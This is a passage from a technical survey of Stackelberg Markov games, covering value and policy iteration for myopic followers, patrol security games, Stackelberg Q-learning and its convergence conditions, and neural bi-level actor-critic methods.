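where $\|r_L\|$ is the leader's largest reward in absolute size. In the example the bound is $32/2^n$, which is 2 after four sweeps, when the actual error is 0.69. The factor of 2 is unnecessary when the sweeps start from zero. The initial error is then $\|v^*\|$, which is at most $\|r_L\|/(1-\gamma_L)$, and each sweep multiplies the error by at most $\gamma_L$. In their shorter paper, Bucarey and colleagues state the bound without the 2.

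A leader who doesn't know $v^*$ can stop when two successive guesses differ by at most a small $\varepsilon$. The value of the policy from the last sweep is then within $2\gamma_L\varepsilon/(1-\gamma_L)$ of the optimum in every state. This bound is $2\varepsilon$ at a discount factor of $1/2$ and $18\varepsilon$ at 0.9, so a patient leader needs a smaller $\varepsilon$ to guarantee the same accuracy.

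Policy iteration starts with any leader policy and the follower's reply to it, and computes the pair's value from every state by solving a system of linear equations, one per state. It then uses these values as the continuation values, solves the matrix game in each state, and adopts the resulting mixtures as the leader's new policy. The values never fall from one iteration to the next, because a new policy that does at least as well as the old one when the leader uses it for one step and then reverts also does at least as well when the leader uses it forever. When the values stop changing, they equal $v^*$.

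In the example, suppose the leader starts with the even mixture and the friendly follower replies R. This pair is worth 7.2 in X and 11.6 in Y. Given these values, D is worth $2 + 5.8 = 7.8$ in X, more than any other option, so the leader switches to D. The new policy is worth 8 in X and 12 in Y, and the next round doesn't change it. Policy iteration finds the exact answer after one improvement, while value iteration still has an error of 0.34 after five sweeps.

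### Two ways to get a myopic follower

Bucarey and colleagues define the class by a strict condition. In every state and against every mixture, the follower's set of best replies must be the same for every value function that one could assign to the follower. They prove that this happens in only two ways:

- the follower's discount factor is zero, or
- the transitions are leader-controlled, so that $P(s' \mid s,a,b)$ is the same for every follower action $b$.

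The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the follower's discount factor is positive and that, for some leader action $a$, two of the follower's actions lead to a state $z$ with different probabilities. If the follower assigns an enormous positive value to $z$ and zero to all other states, it answers $a$ with an action that makes $z$ as likely as possible. If the value of $z$ is instead enormous and negative, it chooses an action that makes $z$ as unlikely as possible. The follower's reply therefore depends on the values it assigns to states, so the game is not in the class.

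The definition of myopic followers in *Can Reinforcement Learning Find Stackelberg-Nash Equilibria in General-Sum Markov Games* also covers, as special cases, leader-controlled games and games whose states come in a fixed order that neither player can influence.

Their main theorem is that for a myopic follower the state-by-state solution is also the best stationary commitment, from every starting state at once. The first step is that the follower's best response to a whole policy is its best immediate reply in each state. This is clear when $\gamma_F = 0$. When the leader controls the transitions, the follower cannot affect which states it visits, so it can raise its total only by raising its reward in some state. The remaining choice between tied replies is a Markov decision process with the leader's rewards. The value $V^{\pi}$ of committing to a stationary policy $\pi$ therefore satisfies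 a Bellman equation in which the leader's mixtures are fixed. Letting the leader choose its mixtures freely for one round can only help, so $V^{\pi} \le T_L V^{\pi}$. Applying $T_L$ repeatedly gives a nondecreasing sequence that converges to $v^*$, so no stationary policy is worth more than $v^*$ in any state, and the state-by-state solution attains $v^*$.

The theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary. For example, Bucarey and colleagues solve a two-state game outside the class, with discount factors of 0.9, in which both players' actions affect the next state. Value iteration, policy iteration and direct optimisation over stationary policies all gave the same solution, with a value to the leader of 26.84 from one state and 28.44 from the other.

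The theorem compares only stationary policies. *Computing Stackelberg Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games (Corrected Version)* (Vorobeychik and Singh, 2012) describes a game with leader-controlled transitions in which a leader with memory does far better. Vorobeychik and Singh had originally published a proof that stationary policies always suffice, which Vincent Conitzer refuted with this example. Play passes through two states in a fixed order and then stays in a third. In the first state, only the follower's action matters. For example, L gives the follower 1 and the leader −100, while R gives both of them 0. In the second state, only the leader's action matters, and U gives the follower −100. A stationary leader cannot react to what happened in the first state, so the follower plays L. If the leader instead commits to playing U after L and D after R, a patient follower plays R and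 the leader loses nothing.

This threat doesn't affect a follower with a discount factor of zero, because such a follower responds in each state only to the leader's current mixture. The leader therefore faces a Markov decision process, in which memory doesn't help, so its best stationary commitment does at least as well as any history-dependent one.

### Team, zero-sum and acyclic games

Even if the follower cares about future rewards and can affect the next state, the game reduces to one-agent planning when the follower's values are a fixed function of the leader's. The operator can then track only the leader's values and compute the follower's from them.

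In a **team game** the players share a discount factor, and the follower's reward is $\mu + \nu r_L$ for constants $\mu$ and $\nu > 0$. The follower's value is then $\mu/(1-\gamma) + \nu v_L$, which rises with the leader's, so any reply that is best for the follower is also best for the leader. The operator becomes a maximum over both players' actions. Vorobeychik and Singh prove the case of identical rewards by treating the two players as one planner who chooses a pair of actions in each state. This planner has an optimal policy that is stationary and deterministic. The leader's part of it is an optimal commitment and the follower's part is a best reply, because a better choice by either player would give a pair that beats the planner's optimum. Commitment can still help in such games. If both players get 1 at (U, L), 2 at (D, R) and 0 elsewhere, simultaneous play can settle on the equilibrium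 (U, L), but if the leader commits to D, the follower plays R and both get 2.

In a **zero-sum game** the follower's value is the negative of the leader's, so its best reply is the one that lowers the leader's value most. The operator maximizes over the leader's mixtures, assuming the worst reply to each. Lloyd Shapley solved zero-sum Markov games with the same calculation in 1953. A minimum over a fixed set of actions changes by no more than the largest change in its terms, so the earlier contraction argument still holds. The follower's tied replies all give the leader the same payoff, so the strong and weak versions are the same.

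The zero-sum result needs equal discount factors as well as opposite rewards. *Asymmetrically Discounted Stochastic Games* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the leader's discount factor is 0.9 and the follower's is 0.1. The follower starts in a state where it can wait, for no reward, or enter a second state. There the leader either pays the follower 1 and sends it back to the start, or takes 1 from it and moves to a final state, where the leader takes 1 from it in every round forever. A leader who cannot commit would always choose the final state, so the follower never enters and both get nothing. If the leader instead commits to sending the follower back with probability 10/19, the follower expects exactly zero from entering, and the leader's discounted total is about 6.6. The players can trade because the impatient follower gives little weight to later payments.

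Bahmani and colleagues also show that, with unequal discount factors, the leader's best strategy may need both memory and randomness. They prove that finding the best commitment is NP-complete if the leader must use a stationary strategy and NP-hard otherwise.

An **acyclic game** never returns to a state it has left, although it may end in a state that it never leaves. Backward induction solves each state once, starting with the final states, so a state-by-state solution always exists and convergence is not an issue. This does not depend on the follower's reply, so the result is weaker than for team or zero-sum games. The solution need not be the best stationary commitment, because backward induction leaves out promises about late states that would influence the follower's early moves.

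### Police patrols on a graph

Bucarey and colleagues tested the method on a patrol game. A defender and an attacker move around a graph of $n$ locations, with the defender as leader. The state records where each player is and whether an attack is under way. The game ends in one of two further states, a successful attack or a caught attacker. The game has $2n^2 + 2$ states in total, or 202 for ten locations.

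In each round, the defender commits to a probability distribution over the locations it can reach in at most two or three steps. The attacker sees this distribution, chooses where to go and decides whether to attack there. The attacker always reaches its chosen location, but a quarter of the time the defender ends up elsewhere on the shortest path to its target. If the attack succeeds, the defender loses 10 and the attacker gains 2 for each of the location's connections. If the defender is there too, the defender gains 10 and the attacker loses 2 for each connection.

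The attacker's moves affect the next state, so the transitions are not leader-controlled. The theorem therefore applies only if the attacker's discount factor is zero. In that case, with $\gamma_L = 0.9$ and sweeps that stop at $\varepsilon = 10^{-4}$, the defender's policy is within 0.0018 of the optimum in every state. Policy iteration was faster than value iteration on all the graphs, and a general-purpose solver for the direct optimisation problem ran out of memory.

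Bucarey and colleagues used as a benchmark a heuristic that treats each state as a separate one-round game. They report the defender's value for both policies, averaged over all states, on graphs of ten locations where each player can move up to two steps.

| Graph | Computed policy, $\gamma_F = 0$ | Heuristic, $\gamma_F = 0$ | Computed policy, $\gamma_F = 0.9$ | Heuristic, $\gamma_F = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
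| Cycle | 9.96 | 8.38 | −17.67 | 6.77 |
| Path | 9.07 | 6.69 | −14.10 | 4.94 |
| T-shape | 10.62 | 8.13 | −12.96 | 6.14 |
| Complete | 89.60 | 89.60 | 89.60 | 89.60 |

Planning ahead against an attacker with no concern for the future raised the defender's average by 19% on the cycle, 36% on the path and 31% on the T-shape. It did not raise the average on the complete graph, where every location is one step from every other, so a defender loses little by being in the wrong place.

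Against a patient attacker, value iteration still converged on every graph, but the theorem no longer guarantees that the result is a good commitment. On three of the four graphs, the computed policy did far worse than the heuristic. However, Bucarey and colleagues valued the heuristic by pairing the defender's one-round policy with the attacker's one-round reply, even when the attacker was patient. A patient attacker would usually have a better reply, which might leave the defender with less than 6.77 on the cycle. The computed policy faces a true best response, so the figures show that it does badly against a patient attacker, but not that the heuristic does better.

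The attacker's figures also contain an error. Bucarey and colleagues list an average of about 130,000 for the attacker on the complete graph, where its payoff from an attack is at most 18.

Value iteration may converge more widely in security games, but the evidence is weaker. Bucarey López (2017), in *Solving Stackelberg Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, reports that it converged on every instance he tried in which the defender gains by guarding the attacked target and the attacker gains when the defender guards another. He conjectured that the two-player operator is always a contraction in these games, but gave no proof. Even if he is right, value iteration can converge to a solution that is poor for the defender, as the patrol results show.

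### How realistic the two conditions are

A discount factor of zero is unrealistic for most followers who play every round. It fits much better when the leader meets a new follower in each round, as when a shop's customers each visit once and care only about that visit. These followers can still affect the state, since what one customer buys can change the stock available to the next.

The assumption that the follower ignores the future fits badly in security, the main application. An attacker who watches an airport for weeks before acting is patient, and much of its skill lies in waiting for the right moment, which such a follower never does.

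Leader-controlled transitions suit games in which the follower's choices don't affect the next state. For example, a passenger who travels without a ticket today does not change where the inspectors will stand tomorrow. Patrol games often meet this condition except in one respect. In an example by Vorobeychik and Singh, a boat guards five targets around Newark Bay and New York Harbor, and the state is the boat's position, which only the defender controls. But an attack ends the game, so the attacker decides when play stops and can weigh attacking now against waiting until the boat is further away. Their version is zero-sum and can be solved as a zero-sum game if the players discount equally. If the two sides valued the targets differently, neither leader control nor the zero-sum property would be available to simplify the game.

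Kudo and Akimoto (2024), in *Policy Iteration for Two-Player General-Sum Stochastic Stackelberg Games*, object to both conditions. The leader can't control the follower's discount factor, which the first condition assumes is zero, and requiring the leader alone to control the transitions rules out many applications. Their example is an online shop whose owner sets the page transitions, advertisements and bonuses for a repeat customer. The customer has reason to think ahead, and their purchases are likely to affect what they see next.

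Wrongly assuming that the follower is myopic can substantially reduce the leader's payoff, as the open-and-shut game shows. The leader's discount factor is fixed at $1/2$, and the follower's, $\gamma_F$, varies. The follower is willing to play R as long as the leader plays U with probability at most $1/(2+\gamma_F)$, and the leader's best commitment is to play U with exactly that probability.

| Follower's discount factor | Highest probability of U at which it plays R | Leader's total if it knows this | Leader's total if it assumes a myopic follower |
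|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.476 | 3.30 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 3.2 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 3.13 | 1 |

The follower's patience reduces the leader's payoff only slightly if the leader knows how patient the follower is. If the leader instead assumes a myopic follower, it plays U half the time, and a follower with any concern for the future then plays L instead of R. Playing U slightly less than half the time would protect the leader against a slightly patient follower while reducing its payoff only a little.

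Dibangoye, Le Marre and colleagues (2025), in *On Dynamic Programming Theory for Leader-Follower Stochastic Games*, are more critical of using the assumption as an approximation. They prove that re-optimising a single stage of the leader's policy may not produce a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, even with the follower's correct long-term values. They conclude that replacing those values with immediate rewards is even less reliable. Their example is the centipede game, in which the players take turns choosing whether to end the game or let a pot grow. Reasoning one stage at a time can end the game early, giving the leader 1 and the follower 0 when they could have received 2 and 4. This criticism does not apply to games whose followers really are myopic, for which the theorem is exact.

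Dibangoye and colleagues also prove that every leader-follower game, with no condition on the follower, reduces to a Markov decision process for the leader if the states are rich enough. They first cut the game off after a finite number of rounds, late enough that the remaining rounds would add almost nothing to the payoffs. A state of the new process is then a set of probability distributions over past play, one for each way the follower could have behaved under the leader's commitments so far. The current set and the leader's next choice of rule determine the next set. The leader collects its reward only at the end, when its policy is complete and the follower's best response is therefore known. The drawback is that these sets grow quickly with the number of rounds.

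## Stackelberg Q-learning

The methods in the previous section require known rewards and transition probabilities. Players who don't know them can instead estimate their Q-functions from play. Ville Könönen's asymmetric multiagent reinforcement learning, published in 2003 and 2004, does this for the model with announced actions.

Könönen builds on **Q-learning**, a method that Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989 for a single agent. The agent keeps a table with an estimate $Q(s,a)$ for every state and action. After taking action $a$ in state $s$, receiving reward $r$ and arriving in state $s'$, it updates one entry:

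$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\Big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big].$$

The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves towards the new estimate in the brackets. The observed next state $s'$ replaces the average over next states in the Bellman equation. The estimate uses the best next action rather than the one the agent goes on to take, so the agent can explore at random and still learn the value of acting optimally.

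Two players could each run this rule and treat the other as part of the environment. Könönen gives a one-round game in which this goes badly:

| | First column | Second column |
|---|---|---|
| **First row** | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Second row** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both players try their actions equally often while learning, the row player learns average payoffs of 0.5 and 1 for its two rows, and the column player learns 1 and 0.5 for its two columns. The row player then picks the second row, the column player picks the first column, and both get nothing. Tables with an entry for every pair of actions avoid this problem, because a row player who leads can see that the column player will answer the second row with the second column, for payoffs of (2, 1).

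### The two updates

The leader's table $Q_L(s,a,b)$ and the follower's table $Q_F(s,a,b)$ both have an entry for every state and pair of actions. Suppose the players choose $a$ and $b$ in state $s$, receive $r_L$ and $r_F$, and arrive in $s'$. To value $s'$, Könönen first finds the follower's reply to each action the leader could announce there, and then the leader's best announcement given those replies:

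$$\phi(s',x) = \arg\max_{y} Q_F(s',x,y), \qquad a^* = \arg\max_{x} Q_L\big(s',x,\phi(s',x)\big), \qquad b^* = \phi(s',a^*).$$

Both tables then move towards their values at the pair $(a^*,b^*)$:

$$Q_L(s,a,b) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_L(s,a,b) + \alpha\big[r_L + \gamma\, Q_L(s',a^*,b^*)\big],$$
$$Q_F(s,a,b) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_F(s,a,b) + \alpha\big[r_F + \gamma\, Q_F(s',a^*,b^*)\big].$$

The whole procedure is short:

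```
set all entries of Q_L and Q_F to zero
repeat, from the current state s:
    the leader plays a and the follower plays b
        (usually the current solution for s, sometimes a random action)
    observe r_L, r_F and the next state s'
    for each leader action x:
        reply(x) = the y with the highest Q_F(s', x, y)
    a* = the x with the highest Q_L(s', x, reply(x))
    b* = reply(a*)
    Q_L(s,a,b) = (1 - α) Q_L(s,a,b) + α [ r_L + γ Q_L(s',a*,b*) ]
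    Q_F(s,a,b) = (1 - α) Q_F(s,a,b) + α [ r_F + γ Q_F(s',a*,b*) ]
    s = s'
```

For example, let the next state be the running matrix game, with its payoffs already in the two tables. The leader would announce D and the follower would reply R, so the next state is worth 2 to the leader and 1 to the follower. If the reward is 0, the old entries are 0, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the new entries are

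$$Q_L = 0.5 \times 0 + 0.5\,(0 + 0.9 \times 2) = 0.9, \qquad Q_F = 0.5 \times 0 + 0.5\,(0 + 0.9 \times 1) = 0.45.$$

A second identical visit raises them to 1.35 and 0.675, and further visits bring them towards 1.8 and 0.9. A leader who could commit to the even mixture would get 2.5 in the next state, but this rule covers only commitments to a single action.

The leader's update uses the replies determined by the follower's table, and the follower's update uses the announcement determined by the leader's table. While both tables are still wrong, a small change in one can switch the action it selects and make the other player's next-state value jump.

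Könönen's *Hierarchical Multiagent Reinforcement Learning in Markov Games* also gives a second description of the leader's choice. The leader finds its highest entry in the state, which is 3 at (U, R) in the running game, and announces the action whose reply brings it closest to this target. The follower replies to U with L, which leaves the leader 2 short, and to D with R, which leaves it 1 short, so the leader announces D. The two descriptions always agree, since no reply can give the leader more than its highest entry. Exploration is easy to add in this form, because the players can replace each maximum or minimum with a random choice that favours the better actions.

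### Comparison with Nash-Q

Hu and Wellman (2003), in *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, also use tables over pairs of actions, but they value the next state by a Nash equilibrium of its matrix game. In the running game, that equilibrium is (U, L), which is worth 1 to each player, so the same update would give 0.45 for both. Könönen treats this rule, his own and two rules that Michael Littman had studied as one update with different ways of valuing the next state. With the running game as the next state, these rules give the following results.

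| Next-state value | Leader | Follower | New entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each player's highest payoff | 3 | 1 | 1.35, 0.45 |
| What each player can guarantee itself | 1 | 0.5 | 0.45, 0.225 |
| Nash equilibrium | 1 | 1 | 0.45, 0.45 |
| Leader announces, follower replies | 2 | 1 | 0.9, 0.45 |

The first rule suits players with identical payoffs. Here its two values are incompatible because no cell gives the leader 3 and the follower 1. The second suits zero-sum games. Könönen reports that both rules converge with probability one, whereas the Nash rule is not generally guaranteed to do so.

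Nash-Q must also handle games with several equilibria. Könönen's small game above has one equilibrium where both players choose their first action, with payoffs (1, 2), another where both choose their second, with payoffs (2, 1), and a third in mixed strategies that gives each player 2/3. If the two players update their tables using different equilibria, the tables are based on different futures that cannot both happen. The players therefore need a shared rule for choosing an equilibrium, and each must compute the list of equilibria in the same way.

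Könönen's rule needs no such agreement when the leader has a single best announcement and the follower has a single best reply to it. The row player, as leader, picks the second row because it pays 2 rather than 1. If the column player led instead, the result would be (1, 2), so the order of moves determines which equilibrium the players reach. The problem returns when there are ties. If the running game paid (2, 5) at UL, the leader would be indifferent between U and D, and the next state would be worth either 5 or 1 to the follower.

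The leader-follower solution also takes less computation than a Nash equilibrium, since it requires only one pass over the pairs of actions in the next state.

### What each player has to know

The leader must predict the follower's replies to compute its update, so it needs the follower's Q-table. Könönen assumes that both players see the state, both actions and both rewards, which lets the leader build a copy of that table during play.

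The follower can learn in two ways. In the first, the leader promises to tell the follower what it would announce in any state, and the follower needs no model of the leader. The leader must report the action it currently considers best, because the follower's update uses that action even if the leader then explores with another. In the second, both players keep both tables and accept their roles, and the leader need not announce anything as long as its best action is unique.

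Seeing the other player's rewards is a strong requirement, because competing firms rarely publish their profits. *Q-learning in a stochastic Stackelberg game* (2019) studies a leader with much less information. Each player sees the state and its own rewards, and the follower sees the leader's action, but the leader never sees the follower's action. This leader cannot fill in a table over pairs of actions, so it cannot run Könönen's update.

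### Könönen's tests

Könönen tested the method on two small robot navigation games that Hu and Wellman had designed. Two players start in the lower corners of a three-by-three grid and move one cell at a time. In the first version each has its own goal. In the second they share a goal, and a barrier above each starting cell stops an upward move half the time. A player earns a reward of 0.9 for reaching its goal, the discount factor is 0.99, and an episode ends when either player reaches its goal. The state is the pair of positions, which gives 81 states and 1,296 entries in each table.

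When two players collide, they go back to where they were. Könönen penalized both players 0.1 for a collision under the symmetric method (the Nash rule), but only the leader under his asymmetric method. He reports each player's average payoff over 50 runs, with player 1 as the leader in the asymmetric method.

| | Separate goals | Shared goal with barriers |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric method | 0.87, 0.87 | 0.51, 0.79 |
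| Asymmetric method | 0.87, 0.87 | 0.37, 0.88 |

With separate goals, both methods reached the best possible result, since a player earns 0.87 by arriving on its fourth move. With a shared goal, the leader earned less than player 1 did under the symmetric method, and the follower earned the full reward for arriving on its third move. Könönen explains that the leader, as the only player fined for collisions, tries the barrier and leaves the clear path to the follower. The result reflects the different fines as well as the different solution, so it is weak evidence on whether leading helps.

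The clearer gain was in computing time. On a four-by-four grid with separate goals, 100,000 episodes took 78 seconds of processor time with the asymmetric method and 237 with the symmetric one. Könönen then used tables over pairs of actions only in states where the players were at most two cells apart, and ordinary one-player tables elsewhere. This cut the times to 48 and 180 seconds.

Könönen used the simplified soccer game to test a related method rather than the two-table update. Two learners play as a team against an opponent with a fixed strategy on a five-by-six grid. They can pass the ball up to two cells, and a goal gives their team a payoff of 1 or −1. Könönen gave the pair one joint policy and improved it directly by following the gradient of its expected payoff. He trained it for 50,000 games and tested it on 1,000, averaging over 20 runs. The number of wins rose quickly at first,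 then slowly, with a small drop after 40,000 games that he attributes to randomness. Since the teammates have identical payoffs, the order of moves only helps them pick the same best pair of actions.

The pricing tests fit the leader's role better. Two brokers sell the same product, which costs them 0.2 a unit, and choose among 25 prices between 0 and 1. The state is the follower's last price. The leader sees it and sets its own price, and the follower then replies. The customer buys from the cheaper broker, or from the leader when prices are equal. Training visited every combination of state and actions 1,000 times, and Könönen then averaged profits over 1,000 test runs of 100 decisions per broker.

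With a discount factor of zero, the leader matches the follower's last price, the follower undercuts it by one step, and the price falls towards cost. In the tests, a discount factor of 0.1 gave both brokers much higher profits. The leader's profit kept rising as the discount factor grew, while the follower's rose less evenly. The previous section's theorems do not guarantee convergence for this game, because the follower's action alone determines the next state. The higher profits show that looking ahead helped both brokers, but not that the tables reached a fixed point.

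Könönen then added a supplier, who sells to both brokers and does not know the highest price they will accept. The supplier and one broker learned, while the other broker always maximised its immediate profit. All three earned more when the learners looked ahead. The learning broker earned slightly less than the short-sighted one because it sometimes raised its price to the maximum.

### Conditions for convergence

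Könönen claims stronger convergence properties for his method than for the symmetric one. But he also writes that no general convergence proof is possible for general-sum games, and he leaves open whether any learning method is sure to reach an equilibrium policy in them. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Bi-Level Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Coordination*, adapt the same updates to neural networks and state explicit conditions under which the values converge to the leader-follower solution:

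- At every point during learning and in every state, some pair of actions has the highest entry in both players' tables at once, and the update uses the values at this pair.
- For each entry, the learning rates add up to infinity but their squares have a finite sum. Rates of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on satisfy this.

Zhang and colleagues omit the proof that these conditions suffice, but the idea is simple. Under the first condition, each player's next-state value is the highest entry for that state in its own table. Each table then follows single-agent Q-learning over pairs of actions, and neither table's updates depend on the other's values. The second condition, which is the usual one for Q-learning to converge, lets each entry keep changing for as long as necessary while averaging out the noise.

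The first condition excludes almost any conflict of interest. The running game violates it, because the leader's highest payoff is at (U, R), where the follower gets 0. Hu and Wellman's proof for Nash-Q also restricts the matrix games that arise during learning. Both of their grid games violated the restrictions, yet learning always converged in the first game. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their condition may fail even at the start of training, and rely on experiments in which the method still converges.

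Convergence is easier to show when the follower's discount factor is zero. If there are no ties, the follower's replies eventually stop changing, and from then on the leader is doing single-agent Q-learning.

An example with three learners in Könönen's *Hierarchical Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* is similarly easy. It has two states, and every action moves play to the other state, so the future adds the same amount to all of a player's entries in a state and never changes anyone's choice. In one state, two players reply to the first player simultaneously, and in the other all three move in order. With a discount factor of 0.99 and 5,000 visits to each combination, the first player's entries changed very little after about 700 iterations. The first player earns 3 and 9 in the two states, and its best entries, 598.492 and 601.508, match the exact solution of $v_1 = 3 + 0.99\,v_2$ and $v_2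 = 9 + 0.99\,v_1$.

Even when the updates converge, the leader may not have found its best whole-policy commitment. Zhang and colleagues note that the Bellman equation behind the method can have solutions other than the best commitment. The best commitment also does not always satisfy the equation, although they describe this as a necessary condition, because the equation rules out threats that the leader would later prefer to drop.

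### An error bound for the planning version

Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Q-Value Iteration for General-Sum Stackelberg Games*, study the version in which the players know the rewards and transition probabilities. Each sweep updates every entry at once, with the exact average over next states:

$$Q_{i,k+1}(s,a,b) = r_i(s,a,b) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a,b)\,Q_{i,k}(s',a^*_k,b^*_k), \qquad i = L,F.$$

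Here $(a^*_k,b^*_k)$ is the leader-follower solution of state $s'$ under the tables after $k$ sweeps. Jeong and Lee assume that rewards and initial entries lie between −1 and 1, that every maximiser is unique, and that the update has a fixed point $Q_*$. They prove that the largest error in either player's table satisfies

$$\|Q_k - Q_*\| \ \le\ \frac{6\gamma^k}{1-\gamma} + \frac{3\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

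The first term vanishes as the sweeps continue, but the second does not. The second term comes from two assumptions, which must hold in every state, both after every sweep and at the fixed point. The first is that the follower's reply gives the leader at most $\varepsilon$ more than any other reply would. The second is that, with the follower's reply held fixed, the leader's action gives the follower at most $\varepsilon$ more than any other leader action would.

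The proof has to deal with the follower switching replies. Suppose the leader's table is off by at most $d_k$ after $k$ sweeps. If the follower's replies were already correct, the leader's value for the next state would also be off by at most $d_k$. A wrong reply can add a further error, which the assumption caps at $\varepsilon$. One more sweep multiplies the total by $\gamma$, so

$$d_{k+1} \le \gamma\,(d_k + \varepsilon), \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad d_k \le \gamma^k d_0 + \frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

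The initial error $d_0$ is at most $2/(1-\gamma)$, so this simpler argument gives a bound less than a third of the published one. Jeong and Lee get the extra factor of 3 because they bound the table from above and below and then add the distances between the two bounds.

Whether either bound is useful depends on $\varepsilon$. Jeong and Lee show that $\varepsilon = 2/(1-\gamma)$ satisfies the assumption in every game. But no entry can exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$ in absolute value, so any two tables differ by at most $2/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.9$ this trivial limit is 20, while the bound with the guaranteed $\varepsilon$ is at least 600. Their bound improves on the trivial limit only if $\varepsilon$ is below 2/3, which the existence result does not guarantee.

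A small $\varepsilon$ requires the follower's reply to be nearly the worst one for the leader, and the leader's action to be nearly the worst one for the follower. Such a game is close to zero-sum, and Q-value iteration converges in zero-sum games anyway. In the running game, the follower's reply to D gives the leader 2, while the other reply would give 0. If the game repeats forever and we divide all payoffs by 3 to fit Jeong and Lee's range, the smallest possible $\varepsilon$ is 2/3, so the limit of their bound equals the trivial bound. Team games, where each player's choice is the best one for the other, can also need a large $\varepsilon$, even though the sweeps always converge in them.

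Jeong and Lee's numerical example has one state, a discount factor of 0.8 and these rewards:

| | Follower's action 1 | Follower's action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader's action 1** | 0.8, 0.3 | 0.2, 0.9 |
| **Leader's action 2** | 0.5, 0.8 | 0.9, 0.1 |

The follower responds to action 1 with action 2, which gives the leader 0.2, and to action 2 with action 1, which gives the leader 0.5. The leader therefore chooses action 2. Over five random initialisations, the errors shrank geometrically and stayed below the bound for both players.

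The result of this example was almost inevitable. With a single state, every entry after the first sweep is its reward plus the same constant, so both players choose correctly from then on and each sweep multiplies the error by exactly 0.8. The smallest $\varepsilon$ that works for both players is then 0.5, the difference between the 0.8 the follower gets and the 0.3 it would get if the leader switched. With this $\varepsilon$ the bound never falls below 7.5. The errors start at no more than 3.9 for the leader and 5.1 for the follower, so they are below the bound before the first sweep.

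Jeong and Lee warn that without suitable conditions the updates may cycle through policies forever instead of settling. Their bound does not rule this out, because it only keeps the tables within a certain distance of a fixed point, and they can cycle inside that distance. A one-state game cannot show such a cycle, because the replies stop changing after the first sweep.

### Coordination with neural networks

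Several later methods use the leader-follower solution even when neither player naturally leads. One variant of Nash-Q mixes Nash and Stackelberg values and is applied to automated vehicle coordination. Zhang and colleagues assign a leader in simultaneous-move games, using the order of moves in place of a rule for choosing among equilibria.

They first compared the two solutions on random matrix games with ten actions per player, drawing 2,000 games for each degree of correlation between the players' payoffs. When the correlation was high, both players earned more on average in the leader-follower solution than in the average Nash equilibrium.

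Zhang and colleagues' learning method, bi-level actor-critic, changes one step of Könönen's update. Könönen's update finds the follower's replies by checking every pair of actions, which is slow when a neural network has to compute each pair's value. Zhang and colleagues train a second network, the actor, to output the follower's reply to any leader action. The leader still picks the action with the highest estimated value given that reply. After training, both players receive a copy of the leader's value network and the follower's actor, so each can compute both actions and they can move simultaneously without communicating.

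Two matrix games test whether this works. In *Escape*, both players get 15 at the action pair (A, X) and 30 at (C, Z). Their payoffs are identical everywhere, and both pairs are equilibria, but the pairs around (C, Z) give a payoff of zero, so a learner can easily get stuck at (A, X). In *Maintain*, only four pairs give nonzero payoffs. The row and column players get 20 and 15 at (A, X), 30 and 0 at (B, X), 10 and 5 at (B, Y), and 5 and 10 at (C, Z).

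A leader who announces A gets 20, since the follower replies X. (A, X) is not a Nash equilibrium, because the leader would do better by switching to B once the follower has chosen X. Zhang and colleagues ran each method 100 times on *Escape* and reported the share of runs that reached the leader-follower solution in each game.

| Method | *Escape*: average payoff to each player | *Escape*: reached (C, Z) | *Maintain*: average payoffs | *Maintain*: reached (A, X) |
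|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bi-level actor-critic | 28.5 | 90% | 20, 15 | 100% |
| Independent Q-networks | 20.55 | 37% | 9.5, 5.5 | 0% |
| MADDPG | 23.4 | 56% | 12, 4.5 | 0% |
| TD3 | 15.3 | 2% | 11.5, 5 | 0% |

MADDPG and TD3 train each player's policy with a value network that takes both players' actions as input, while independent Q-networks do not account for the other player. Two other methods, designed for cooperative games, never reached (C, Z). Zhang and colleagues' own method failed to reach it in 10% of *Escape* runs. They attribute this to neural network approximation and say that a tabular version confirmed it.

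In *Maintain*, learners who look for a Nash equilibrium cannot stay at (A, X), so their score of 0% follows from the design of the game. But the game shows that Zhang and colleagues' convergence condition is not necessary. Their method reached the leader-follower solution every time, even though the row player's highest payoff is at (B, X), where the other player gets nothing.

In the last test, a car on a side road merges onto a highway in front of or behind a car in the main lane. The car that passes first gets a reward of 50 and the other gets 10, but each gets -10 if they crash. The main-lane car is the leader. Over ten random seeds, it went first in 72.2% of cases with bi-level actor-critic, compared with 58.2% for independent Q-networks, 37.5% for MADDPG and 38.6% for TD3. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the other cases to the merging car starting so much faster that it could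 not wait. The cars crashed more often with bi-level actor-critic than with independent Q-networks, in 2.6% of cases compared with 0.5%.

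## Why solving state by state can fail

Value iteration and Stackelberg Q-learning take the values of later states as given when they solve each state. This works in a Markov decision process but can fail in a Stackelberg Markov game. Yevgeniy Vorobeychik and Satinder Singh published a theorem in 2012 and then withdrew it, and the two mistakes in its proof explain most of what goes wrong with state-by-state methods.

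### The withdrawn theorem

*Computing Stackelberg Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games* (Vorobeychik and Singh, 2012) claims, as its first contribution, that every discounted stochastic game has a strong Stackelberg equilibrium in which the leader's policy is stationary and the follower's is stationary and deterministic. If this were true, the leader could always ignore the past, and an algorithm would only have to search over one mixture of actions for each state.

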